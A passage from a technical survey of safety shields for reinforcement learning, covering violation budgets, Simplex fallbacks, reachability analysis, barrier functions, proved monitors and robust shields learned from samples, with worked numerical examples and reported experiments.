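In the power management task, where the agent serves requests on a limited battery, the risk was 47.9% with or without the step-by-step shield, against a limit of 1%. On the large drone grid, the same kind of shield stayed within the limit, though nothing guaranteed that it would, and allowed more actions than the online shield. The online shield needs more computation and memory (up to about 430 megabytes in these tests) because it stores the histories it has approved.

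### The violation budget

The impossibility proof applies to shields that observe only what the agent has done so far. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) has the agent provide the missing information. At every moment the agent has a *violation budget*, which is the probability of breaking the rule that it is still allowed from its present state onward.

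1. The algorithm computes the least achievable risk β(s) of every state s. This is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the lowest value, over all actions a, of Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(s′), the average least risk of the states that may follow. The usual way to solve such equations approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives an upper bound.
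2. The budget starts at p. If the least risk of the starting state is higher than p, no policy can meet the requirement.
3. The agent proposes an action and declares a budget v(s′) for each state that may follow. It may not declare less than that state's least achievable risk.
4. The shield allows the proposal if the expected next budget, Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), does not exceed the present budget.
5. The environment moves to one of the possible states, and the budget declared for that state becomes the present one.

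Suppose the budget is 0.05. One possible next state is risky, with a least risk of 0.3, and the others have a least risk of zero. Action A reaches the risky state with probability 0.1, so it needs a budget of at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the shield allows it. Action B reaches the risky state with probability 0.2, so it needs at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the shield blocks it.

The agent may still choose B some of the time. If it picks B with probability q and A otherwise, the expected budget is 0.06q + 0.03(1 − q), which is at most 0.05 when q is at most two thirds. The shield therefore has to check the agent's probabilities, and the action must be drawn with those probabilities. An agent that could repeat the draw until it got B would exceed its budget.

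Choosing A for certain leaves 0.02 of the risk budget unused, which the agent can pass on. It could declare a budget of 0.3 for the bad state and about 0.022 for the others, since 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.022 is about 0.05. The budget then rises if the agent reaches the bad state and falls otherwise. It has to rise in the bad state because no choice of actions from there can keep the risk below 0.3.

The guarantee holds because the expected budget never increases, so it is always at most p. The budget in an unsafe state is always 1, because that is the state's least risk, so a greater than p chance of being in an unsafe state would be enough to push the expected budget above p. The agent always has a permitted choice, since it can take the safest action and declare the least risk for every state that may follow.

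In the three-state example, a risk budget of 20% prevents a second risky action. The first carries a 0.1 chance of immediate disaster, which leaves a budget of at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, for the second state. Another risky action there would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that took the harmless action first still has its full budget of 0.2, so it may take the risky action in the second state.

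The budget also avoids the problem of the two rooms. Before the coin toss, the agent must divide its 50% between them. If it declares a risk of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, it may use the fatal exit only on the left. Both safe agents can carry out their plans, but each must reveal its plan in advance.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit holds throughout training and that the best policy within the limit remains available if the least risks are exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends both results to environments whose probabilities are known only as ranges.

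The 2025 experiments used risk limits between 0.1% and 5% and models with up to about 100,000 states. The shielded agent kept to the limit in every task and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for respecting a safety constraint. But it has more to learn than an unshielded agent, because its states include a budget and its actions include declarations. It learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where the direct route to the goal led through lava.

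*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler fix that requires no declarations. It gives each step its own risk limit, and the limits add up to no more than p. For a run of 100 steps with p = 5%, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. If the probabilities are exact, this meets the overall requirement. But equal limits would block an action with a 1% risk even if the agent took no other risk in the whole run.

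### When zero risk is still the better demand

Supporters of worst-case shields can reply that the probabilities have to be estimated from data. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives missing data as one reason to leave probabilities out. If action A really reached the bad state 20% of the time, it would need a budget of 0.06, but a shield that assumed 10% would still allow it. A worst-case model only has to list the bad state as a possible outcome.

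A small p can also permit a lot of harm. Under a limit of 1% per flight, a company that makes 1,000 flights a day could average ten crashes a day. An opponent who is trying to cause a collision doesn't act with fixed probabilities, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what the opponent will do next.

Worst-case shields therefore suit hazards that the agent can always avoid, such as two roads getting a green light at once or a tank overflowing when the flow has known bounds. They also suit hostile surroundings and machines that must run indefinitely. Shields that allow a stated risk suit missions of limited length in which the main dangers are random and well measured, such as wind or occasional sensor failures. If even the lowest achievable risk is more than people will accept, neither kind of shield can help, and the engineers have to change the machine or the task.

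## Proving the control safe from the equations of motion

Most of the shields described so far need a finite list of states, such as the water tank's whole-litre levels or the cells the drones move between. A real car can be at any distance from a wall and travel at any speed, so an engineer who wants a finite list has to divide these quantities into cells, which tend to be either too coarse or too many. Control theorists start from the equations of motion instead. The physics of a braking car is well established, and a single inequality between speed and distance can cover infinitely many states, including speeds that nobody has tried.

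Fulton and Platzer add in *Safe AI for CPS* that self-driving cars and drones have become too complex for testing alone to establish their safety. (CPS stands for "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls a physical machine.) A proof made at the design stage can rule out whole classes of errors.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute the most permissive safe control for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden switches. The methods below therefore either block more than necessary or work only for machines with fairly simple equations.

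### Handing over to a simple controller

The simplest method is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. A monitor switches control of the machine between a complex, unverified controller, such as a learning agent, and a *fallback controller* simple enough for engineers to trust. The complex controller stays in charge as long as the fallback could still rescue the machine, and the monitor switches to the fallback just before that stops being true.

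F-16 fighter jets carry a system that works this way. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that flying an intact aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots black out. The system compares the jet's path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, whatever the pilot is doing.

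This takes little computation, because the engineers have to analyse only the fallback. They need to know the states from which it works, and the monitor needs a correct reading of the current state. But the fallback's abilities limit what the agent can do. If a car's fallback can only brake, the monitor will stop the car even when it could easily have steered round the obstacle.

### Working backwards from the collision

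Claire Tomlin and other control theorists use *reachability analysis* to find the states from which at least one controller could avoid a collision. The method works backwards from the collision, much like the search that produces a shield. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in continuous time. One player steers the machine, and the other controls disturbances, such as the wind or a second aircraft, within fixed limits. The second player can respond instantly to the first player's every move, so the result holds in the worst case.

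US rules require two airliners to stay at least five miles apart, so the states to avoid are those in which they are closer than that. The analysis adds every state from which the second aircraft could come that close no matter what the first one does.

For a car heading towards a wall, pencil and paper are enough. Say the car brakes at 5 m/s², but a slope or a tailwind may take away up to 1 m/s² of that. In the worst case it slows at 4 m/s² and needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. If the wall is d metres away, the quantity

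V = d − v²/8

is the distance that will be left when the car stops, if it brakes now and the disturbance does its worst. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, V is 2.5 metres. The agent may drive as it likes while V is positive, and the control has to brake fully when V falls to zero. If V is already negative, a bad enough slope makes the crash unavoidable.

Few machines have such a simple formula. In general, V is the solution of a partial differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid of sample states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, just as a shield's states multiply with each drone added to its model. With 100 sample values per variable, ten variables need 10²⁰ points. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that grid methods are practical only for fewer than six variables,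 while a common model of a quadrotor drone has ten.

Engineers have two ways past this limit. Sometimes the equations split into smaller groups that a computer can solve separately, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable model of a drone near hover. Otherwise, a neural network can learn an approximation of V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate approximations for test problems with up to 80 variables. But Park and Tu (2026) note in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the results depend heavily on which states the network trains on. A small error where V is close to zero can also misclassify a doomed state as safe.

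*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) measured how often this matters for a ten-variable drone flying among spherical obstacles. The drone collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs with the best method, depending on the room, and in 0.1% to 13.2% with an older method. One collision in 25,000 runs may be good enough for some purposes, but it is a test result and no longer a proof of safety.

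### Slowing the agent down near the limit

A control that waits until V reaches zero and then brakes as hard as it can is safe but rough. *Barrier functions* tighten the limit gradually. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the safe set forever if and only if h is not falling at any point where it equals zero.

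Some later versions demanded that h never fall anywhere, which would forbid a robot to take even one step towards a wall. The modern condition allows h to fall, but only slowly when it is small:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The engineers choose α, a positive number. (More generally, any function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero can replace αh.) A filter between the agent and the machine picks the action closest to the agent's among those that satisfy the condition. If the agent's action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

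Suppose a robot at position x = 8 can move along a line towards a wall at position 10, and its action is its velocity u. Its distance to the wall is h = 10 − x, which is now 2. This distance shrinks at rate u, so dh/dt = −u. With α = 1, the condition becomes −u + 2 ≥ 0, or u ≤ 2. If the agent requests a velocity of 5, the filter reduces it to 2. Requests for 1 or for −5, which moves the robot away from the wall, go through unchanged.

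At position 9 the highest speed is 1, and at 9.9 it is 0.1. If the agent keeps requesting a speed of 5, the remaining distance after t seconds is 2e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.74 after one second and 0.10 after three, but never zero. A larger α allows higher speeds. With α = 5 the robot could move at up to 10 from the same starting point, so the filter would leave the request for 5 unchanged.

The condition also helps if a measurement error or a push puts the robot at 10.1. Then h is −0.1, and the filter makes the robot back away at a speed of at least 0.1. Ames and colleagues prove that, in general, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set and draws it back if it is outside. Like the proof for a shield, this proof does not depend on the agent.

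But the proof assumes that the filter corrects the action at every instant. A computer corrects it only at intervals, and a robot that holds the speed of 2 for more than one second hits the wall. With α = 5, a robot moving at the highest permitted speed can safely go at most 0.2 seconds between corrections.

The machine must also be able to do what the filter requires. A driver controls a car's acceleration, so if h is the distance to the wall, nothing the driver does can change dh/dt at that instant, and the filter can't use dh/dt to choose between actions. The engineers need an h that includes the speed, like V in the braking example. Even then, the filter may have no permitted action left if the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the actuators, such as the brakes. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control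 Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* and provide tests that detect it in advance, mostly for systems with linear equations.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) designed the filter, with cars in mind, as a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time. Finding a suitable h takes much more computation. Singletary and colleagues note that once the actuators have limits, the safe set generally comes from the same kind of equation as in reachability analysis, so the computation again grows exponentially. Engineers can use a simpler h instead. Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier work on learning agents that used only barrier functions made of straight lines and planes, which are easy to compute but block far more than necessary.

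### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues avoid the search for a formula by combining a barrier function with a fallback controller. Their system, Guardrails, simulates what would happen if the fallback took over now. It sets h to the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, and it also requires the path to end in a region where the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. It then mixes the two commands:

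command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The number β determines how late the fallback comes in. With β = 1, the fallback's share is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and 100% when h is zero. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and regains it by turning away from the limit.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped test Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024, in 14 tests over five flights. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling and to leave the permitted airspace, sometimes trying to break two limits at once. The jet stayed within all the limits.

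The jet did exceed a third kind of limit, on load. The engineers had capped the commanded load at 4 g (four times normal gravity), but the measured load went over by fractions of a g. Guardrails relied on a simplified model that treated the jet as a point mass and ignored wind, and the real actuators responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin below the limit or using a more detailed actuator model. They also found that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and that the filter began to intervene fairly far from the floor.

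In these tests, a person gave the commands instead of a learning agent. But the proof assumes very little about the commands, and a pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for an agent that is only exploring.

### Proving the program and the physics together

A barrier function deals with continuous motion, but the agent's control is a computer program that makes a decision, waits a fraction of a second and makes another. *Differential dynamic logic*, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, describes both in one formula:

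init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here "ctrl" is the program that chooses an action, and "plant" is the set of differential equations that the machine follows until the next decision. The star means that these two steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the machine starts in a state that satisfies "init", it will satisfy "safe" however long it runs and whatever permitted choices the program makes.

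*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent one for a car approaching a stop sign. The car may brake at any decision, but it may accelerate only if it would still have room to stop after accelerating until the next decision.

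Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s², it makes a decision every 0.5 seconds, and it brakes at 5 m/s². The test adds up as follows:

- While accelerating, the car covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres.
- Its speed is then 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres.

The car therefore needs 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres, so it may accelerate when the wall is 18 metres away but has to brake at 17 metres.

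The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. Here it is that the car could stop in time if it braked now. This is true at the start because "init" requires it, and braking keeps it true. Accelerating when the test allows it also keeps it true, since a car that starts with the minimum 17.35 metres reaches 11 m/s with 12.1 metres left, exactly enough to stop. As long as the invariant is true, the car has not passed the wall. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, so one proof covers every speed, decision interval and pair of positive acceleration and braking rates.

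However, the control allows only the actions that the engineers programmed, even when others would be safe. With the wall 17 metres away, the car could also coast for half a second, which would need 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The program offers only braking and acceleration, so the car has to brake. To add a "coast" option, the engineers would have to add a test for it and extend the proof.

This method doesn't need a grid, but it takes more human work because someone has to find the invariant, often with the help of KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs. Fulton and colleagues say the method is typically used on small but detailed models, with perhaps 10 to 15 differential equations for a car or a quadcopter. Detailed physical models take a lot of effort to build and are often too complex to verify.

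### Two monitors for a learning agent

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer apply such proofs to an agent as it learns, a method they call *justified speculative control*. The engineers first prove a formula like the one above for a program that allows several actions in most states. KeYmaera X then turns the formula into two quick checks that run alongside the agent.

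The *controller monitor* takes the present state and a proposed action, and checks whether the proved program could have produced that action. For the car, this is the 17.35-metre test. The *model monitor* takes the previous state, the action and the state that followed, and checks whether the equations allow that result. If the car accelerates for half a second from 10 m/s, it should reach 11 m/s and travel 5.25 metres. Any other result means the equations do not describe this road or this car.

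At each step, the algorithm first uses the model monitor to check whether what just happened fits the equations. If it does, the agent chooses from the actions that pass the controller monitor, so the control works as a pre-shield. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions is no longer justified once the equations have failed, so the agent might do better by experimenting.

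Fulton and Platzer prove that, with any reinforcement learning algorithm, every state the agent reaches during learning is safe as long as the equations describe the environment correctly. The proof also covers the finished policy if the engineers supply a safe fallback. In their view, the advantage over Simplex is that the proof itself carries over to the learning agent.

The model monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has occurred. Suppose a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², and the car has just accelerated to 11 m/s with 12.1 metres left. It brakes, and half a second later its speed is 9.75 m/s instead of the expected 8.5. The monitor detects the mismatch at once, but the wall is now less than 7 metres away and the car needs 19 metres to stop. Letting the agent try any action after a mismatch is also questionable. A Simplex design would hand over to the fallback controller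 instead, though that would not save the car in this case either.

### The cruise control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or falling behind. The agent could accelerate, brake or keep its relative speed, and it learned by Q-learning, a basic model-free algorithm. After training, they ran the learned policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. The table below gives the number of starting states from which the car crashed, fell behind, or kept a steady distance.

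| Environment | Training steps | With the monitors | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| as modelled | 1,000 | 0; 12,559; 289 | 10,644; 2,162; 42 |
| as modelled | 100,000 | 0; 12,375; 473 | 10,492; 2,284; 72 |
| with position errors | 1,000 | 3; 12,539; 306 | 10,950; 1,745; 153 |
| with position errors | 100,000 | 5; 12,359; 484 | 10,561; 2,242; 45 |

With a correct model, the monitored car never crashed, as the theorem predicts, but even after 100,000 steps it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitors reduced the number of such states, but by their own figures there were more than five times as many as without the monitors. Good outcomes did rise with the monitors, from 72 to 473 out of 12,848. The unmonitored agent still crashed from 82% of the starting states, so it had hardly learned the task and is a weak comparison.

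In the second half of the table, the simulator deviated from the model by design, shifting the relative position of the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. The monitored car crashed from a handful of starting states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all the crashes to the injected errors. In a variant, the agent also earned a reward for returning to states that fitted the model. When the errors came with a probability of 50%, this reward reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. The errors were small and brief, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a lasting error, such as one caused by worn brakes.

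### From known positions to camera images

In these experiments, the monitors read the cars' exact positions from the simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, used images instead of exact positions. Before the agent starts learning, they train an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. They need only one picture of each object and one of the background, which a program combines into thousands of artificial scenes.

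During learning, the agent receives the whole image and proposes an action. The detector turns the same image into positions, and the controller monitor checks the action against them. If the action is unsafe, the guard acts as a post-shield and replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The detector does not need to recognise objects that affect only the reward.

The safety proof now needs a limit ε on the detector's error. If the camera might misjudge a distance by up to 1 metre, the car at 10 m/s needs a measured gap of 18.35 metres before it may accelerate. The proof also assumes that the initial state is safe, that at least one safe action is available in every state the agent can reach by safe actions, and that the models of the physics and of the agent's possible actions are correct. Hunt and colleagues left out the model monitor, so nothing in their system would detect when these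 assumptions are violated.

They tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with and without their guard on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions in training, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with guard | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one kind of object, avoid another | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
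| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, an obstacle vanishes when the agent hits it, and new messes appear that the agent can clean up for more reward. An agent that follows only the reward therefore has a reason to crash. The guard prevents such crashes without a change to the reward, although neither agent learned to do this task well.

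These results show that a camera can feed a proved monitor when the pictures are simple. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", but the objects in the tests had a constant size and looked much like the training images. The tests therefore give little evidence about whether a detector could stay within ε on a real street at night.

Fulton and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the camera study, are less confident. They write that proofs about physical systems usually assume that the control has the position of every relevant object, that its designers know what every other driver or machine might do, and that the equations accurately predict the effects of actions. They say all three assumptions fail in real autonomous systems. They propose that when the equations are wrong, the control should identify why its prediction failed,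 build a new model from its observations, and construct a new controller with a new proof.

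## Letting the control learn its environment model as it goes

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², as it might on a dry road. If ice cuts the braking to 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres. Engineers who don't know the road in advance could design the control for ice, but it would then keep the car much farther from everything than necessary on dry roads. A control designed for dry roads would fail on ice, even if it had been proven safe.

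Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe this as a basic limitation of any safety analysis that relies on a model. But they add that designers are never completely ignorant. Designers usually know roughly how the machine behaves and lack details such as air resistance or the slope of the ground. Researchers who take this view want the control to start with cautious assumptions, learn the details as the agent runs, and loosen its limits as the evidence comes in.

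### Learning the size of a disturbance

The reachability analysis in the previous section needs a limit on how strongly the wind or a slope can push the machine. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) proposed learning that limit from the machine's own motion. At each step, the control subtracts the motion the equations predict from the motion it measures. The difference measures the disturbance in that state.

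A *Gaussian process* turns such scattered measurements into an estimate for every state, with a standard deviation that is small near the measurements and larger far from them. The control then uses the range within, say, three standard deviations of the estimate as its new limit on the disturbance and repeats the reachability analysis.

For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² is heading for a wall at 10 m/s. With no data, the engineers might allow for a slope that reduces braking by up to 2 m/s², so the car would need 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 metres to stop. If they then measure the reduction as 0.5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1, they can allow for 0.8 m/s², which is three standard deviations above the estimate. They can then plan for braking at 4.2 m/s² and a stopping distance of 11.9 metres.

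Repeating the analysis can take minutes, which is too long if a gust has just hit the machine, so the control also runs a quick check of each new measurement. If a measured disturbance is close to the edge of the expected range, the control stops the agent from going anywhere less safe than its present state. For example, if the car could currently stop with 2.5 metres to spare, 2.5 metres becomes the new minimum. Akametalu and colleagues prove that this can keep the machine safe even if the expected range is wrong in many states. The range only has to be right in all the states that share one particular safety margin between zero and the new minimum, because the machine would have to pass through one of those states before an accident.

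Fisac and colleagues refine the check by computing the probability, given every measurement so far, that the disturbance is still within its range. When that probability falls too low, the control switches to the safe controller. Ideally, it would check a whole set of states at once, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points, so they offer a faster version that checks only the present state. They concede that this version does not guarantee safety overall.

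They tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which had to stay between the floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres up. It started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. They then switched on a fan, creating a disturbance the quadrotor had never encountered. It backed away from the airflow when it used the quick check, but could hit the ground without the check.

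This is better evidence than a simulation, but the analysis covered only two variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadrotor's exact position. Like reachability analysis, Gaussian processes require a lot of computation as the number of variables grows.

The standard deviations also depend on an assumption about how quickly the disturbance changes from place to place. If the Gaussian process is built for wind that varies gradually, it will give a small standard deviation between two calm measurements, even if a narrow jet blows there. Feng and colleagues object that engineers can't easily check such assumptions. Predicting several steps ahead is harder still, because each step starts from an uncertain state. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, report that existing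 planning methods of this kind either lose their guarantee by approximating the uncertainty or are too cautious to be useful. Their sampling-based method avoids both problems in two simulated examples.

### Changing the equations and the proof together

A Gaussian process adds a correction to otherwise unchanged equations. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) change the equations themselves and revise the proof to match.

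Before the agent starts, the engineers prepare a set of candidate models. Each consists of differential equations, a control program, and a proof that the program is safe if the equations are right. Fulton and Platzer provide operations that change all three together. One adds an error term to the equations, widens the control program's safety margins to match, and repairs the proof. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and changes the control program so that the agent avoids the whole circle. A further operation builds all three parts from recorded data alone, but only for some systems with linear equations.

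As the agent runs, the algorithm allows only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate model. After each step, it discards any candidate whose model monitor, which checks the candidate's equations against what happened, finds a mismatch.

Suppose the two candidate models are a dry road, where the car brakes at 5 m/s², and a wet road, where it brakes at 2.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car in the previous section needed 17.35 metres before it could accelerate for another half second. On the wet road it needs 5.25 + 11² / (2 × 2.5) = 29.45 metres, so it must keep that distance while both candidates remain. If the car brakes from 10 m/s for half a second and slows to 7.5 m/s, the road must be dry, because on a wet road it would still be doing 8.75 m/s. The algorithm discards the wet candidate, and the distance required at 10 m/s drops back to 17.35 metres. One version of the algorithm looks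 for safe actions that are informative in this way.

In the previous section, the car discovered the wet road only when it was too late to stop. Here it would have kept a safe distance from the start, because one of the candidate models assumes a wet road. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never breaks the rule, provided the set contains an accurate model and at least one action is always safe under all the remaining candidates. They tested this on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor. The car never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 crashes under their earlier method, which lets the agent try anything once its single model fails. The agent also earned more reward with the new method.

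The test suited the method because the unknown factor stayed constant throughout each episode. The algorithm does not bring back a candidate it has discarded, so a car that ruled out the wet road in the morning has no protection if rain starts later. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when the car moves to a new subtask, such as from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing, but somebody has to specify in advance where conditions may change. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but leaves fewer actions that are safe under all of them.

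### One proof for a whole family of models

Feng and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a continuous family. In one of their examples, a train must stop before the end of its assigned track, but a command of u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. A θ below 1 might mean weak brakes, and a positive φ might be the pull of a downhill slope.

The engineers prove safety once, with the bounds on θ and φ left open. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can always count on slowing down at

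(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ).

Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.1. The train can then brake at 0.6 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 750 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It measures its acceleration as it runs. If a command of 0 gives −0.02 m/s² and a command of 0.5 gives 0.43, θ is about 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Measurements are noisy, so the shield combines many such pairs and sets its bound on θ a little below the estimate. If the bounds become θ at least 0.85 and φ at most 0.05, the train can brake at 0.8 m/s² or more and stop within 563 metres. The proof holds for any valid bounds, so nobody has to redo it. The method also checks that tighter bounds can never make a safe state unsafe.

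The unknown can also vary along the track. Suppose the engineers know only that the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre. A measurement at one point then bounds the effect at every other point, and the bound loosens by k for each metre of distance. As the train moves on, the shield uses this loosening bound until a new measurement tightens it.

A bound inferred from noisy data always has some chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore give the agent a limited safety budget for its inferences and show that the agent can learn how best to allocate that budget.

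This approach requires an expert to choose the family, find the proof and write the rules for drawing inferences from measurements. The guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as the value of k and the size of the sensor noise. An engineer can check these by surveying the track or testing the sensor, but the assumptions behind a Gaussian process are harder to check.

### Counting outcomes and guarding against the worst case

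In tasks with a finite number of states, the unknowns are usually the transition probabilities. The shields with a violation budget (the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still spend) needed exact values for these. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, replaces each exact value with a range:

1. **Sample.** For every action in every state, the algorithm collects a number of transitions and counts how often each next state follows.
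2. **Put an interval around each frequency.** The interval is wide enough to contain the true probability with a chosen confidence. Together the intervals define a *robust MDP*, which contains every set of probabilities consistent with them.
3. **Find the least risk in the worst case.** For each state, the algorithm computes the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee if an adversary picks the probabilities from the intervals. The equation is the one for the least risk β(s) given earlier, except that the adversary first chooses the probabilities that make each action look worst.
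4. **Shield as before.** The shield applies the same budget test, with the adversary's worst choice of probabilities in place of exact ones.

In the earlier example, with a budget of 0.05 and a bad state whose least risk was 0.3, the shield allowed an action that led to the bad state 10% of the time. Now suppose that 10% is only the frequency in the samples, so the true probability may be higher. A simple formula, Hoeffding's bound, states that with 99% confidence the true probability differs from the observed frequency by at most √(ln 200 / 2N) after N samples. The other possible next states have a least risk of zero, so the worst case is simply the top of the interval:

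| Samples | Highest plausible probability | Budget needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.079 | blocked |
| 250 | 0.203 | 0.061 | blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.151 | 0.045 | allowed |
| 10,000 | 0.116 | 0.035 | allowed |

The decision changes at about 600 samples. The 2026 shield uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is tighter because counts of rare events vary less. After 250 samples, it would put the upper limit near 0.16 and already allow the action.

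A real task has many such intervals, and all of them have to be right. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. By Hoeffding's bound, this would only increase the number of samples needed in the example from 600 to about 1,200.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. If all the intervals contain the true values, any agent that obeys the shield keeps its risk of breaking the rule within the stated limit, both during and after learning. The confidence level, such as 95%, is the chance that sampling produces intervals that all contain the true values. If they don't, nothing is guaranteed. The shield is also as permissive as the data allow. Under some technical conditions, it allows every policy that would be safe for all members of the robust MDP, and as the intervals shrink, it approaches the best shield for the true probabilities.

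Counting can never prove that an event is impossible. Even if an action has led to the same state 500 times, it might lead to a different one on the 501st. The designers must therefore either know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, it takes about 530 identical results to rule out another outcome with 99% confidence.

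### Why a best guess is not enough

A simpler shield would treat the observed frequencies as exact. Suppose the action leads to the bad state 20% of the time, so it needs a budget of 0.06 and the shield should block it. After 20 samples, there is a 41% chance that the bad state has come up three times or fewer, in which case the simple shield would allow the action. Even after 250 samples, the chance of this mistake is about 9%. In a task with thousands of actions, the shield will make many such mistakes, and an agent seeking reward is likely to find the ones that increase its reward.

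*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares both kinds of shield on two versions each of three tasks: filling a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The algorithm took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and aimed for an overall confidence of 95%. The shields based on frequencies alone often earned high rewards, but they frequently broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the limit whenever the algorithm could construct them. With few samples, they earned less than a shield built from the true probabilities, and no robust shield could meet the limit in a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors. With more samples, the robust shields earned nearly as much as the shield built from the true probabilities.

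Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. That is enough to expose a badly unsafe shield but not to tell a 3% risk from a 5% one, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof. The method also needs many samples. The Pac-Man shield has 4,624 states even though it ignores the coins. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, sampling just one action in each state would take more than 90 million samples, which a simulator can supply but a physical robot can't.

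### Keeping a way back

*Recovery-based* shields can work with a less complete model. It only has to predict whether a backup controller could still rescue the agent after its next action, not the consequences of every action everywhere. This is the Simplex idea from the previous section, with a learned model in place of known equations.

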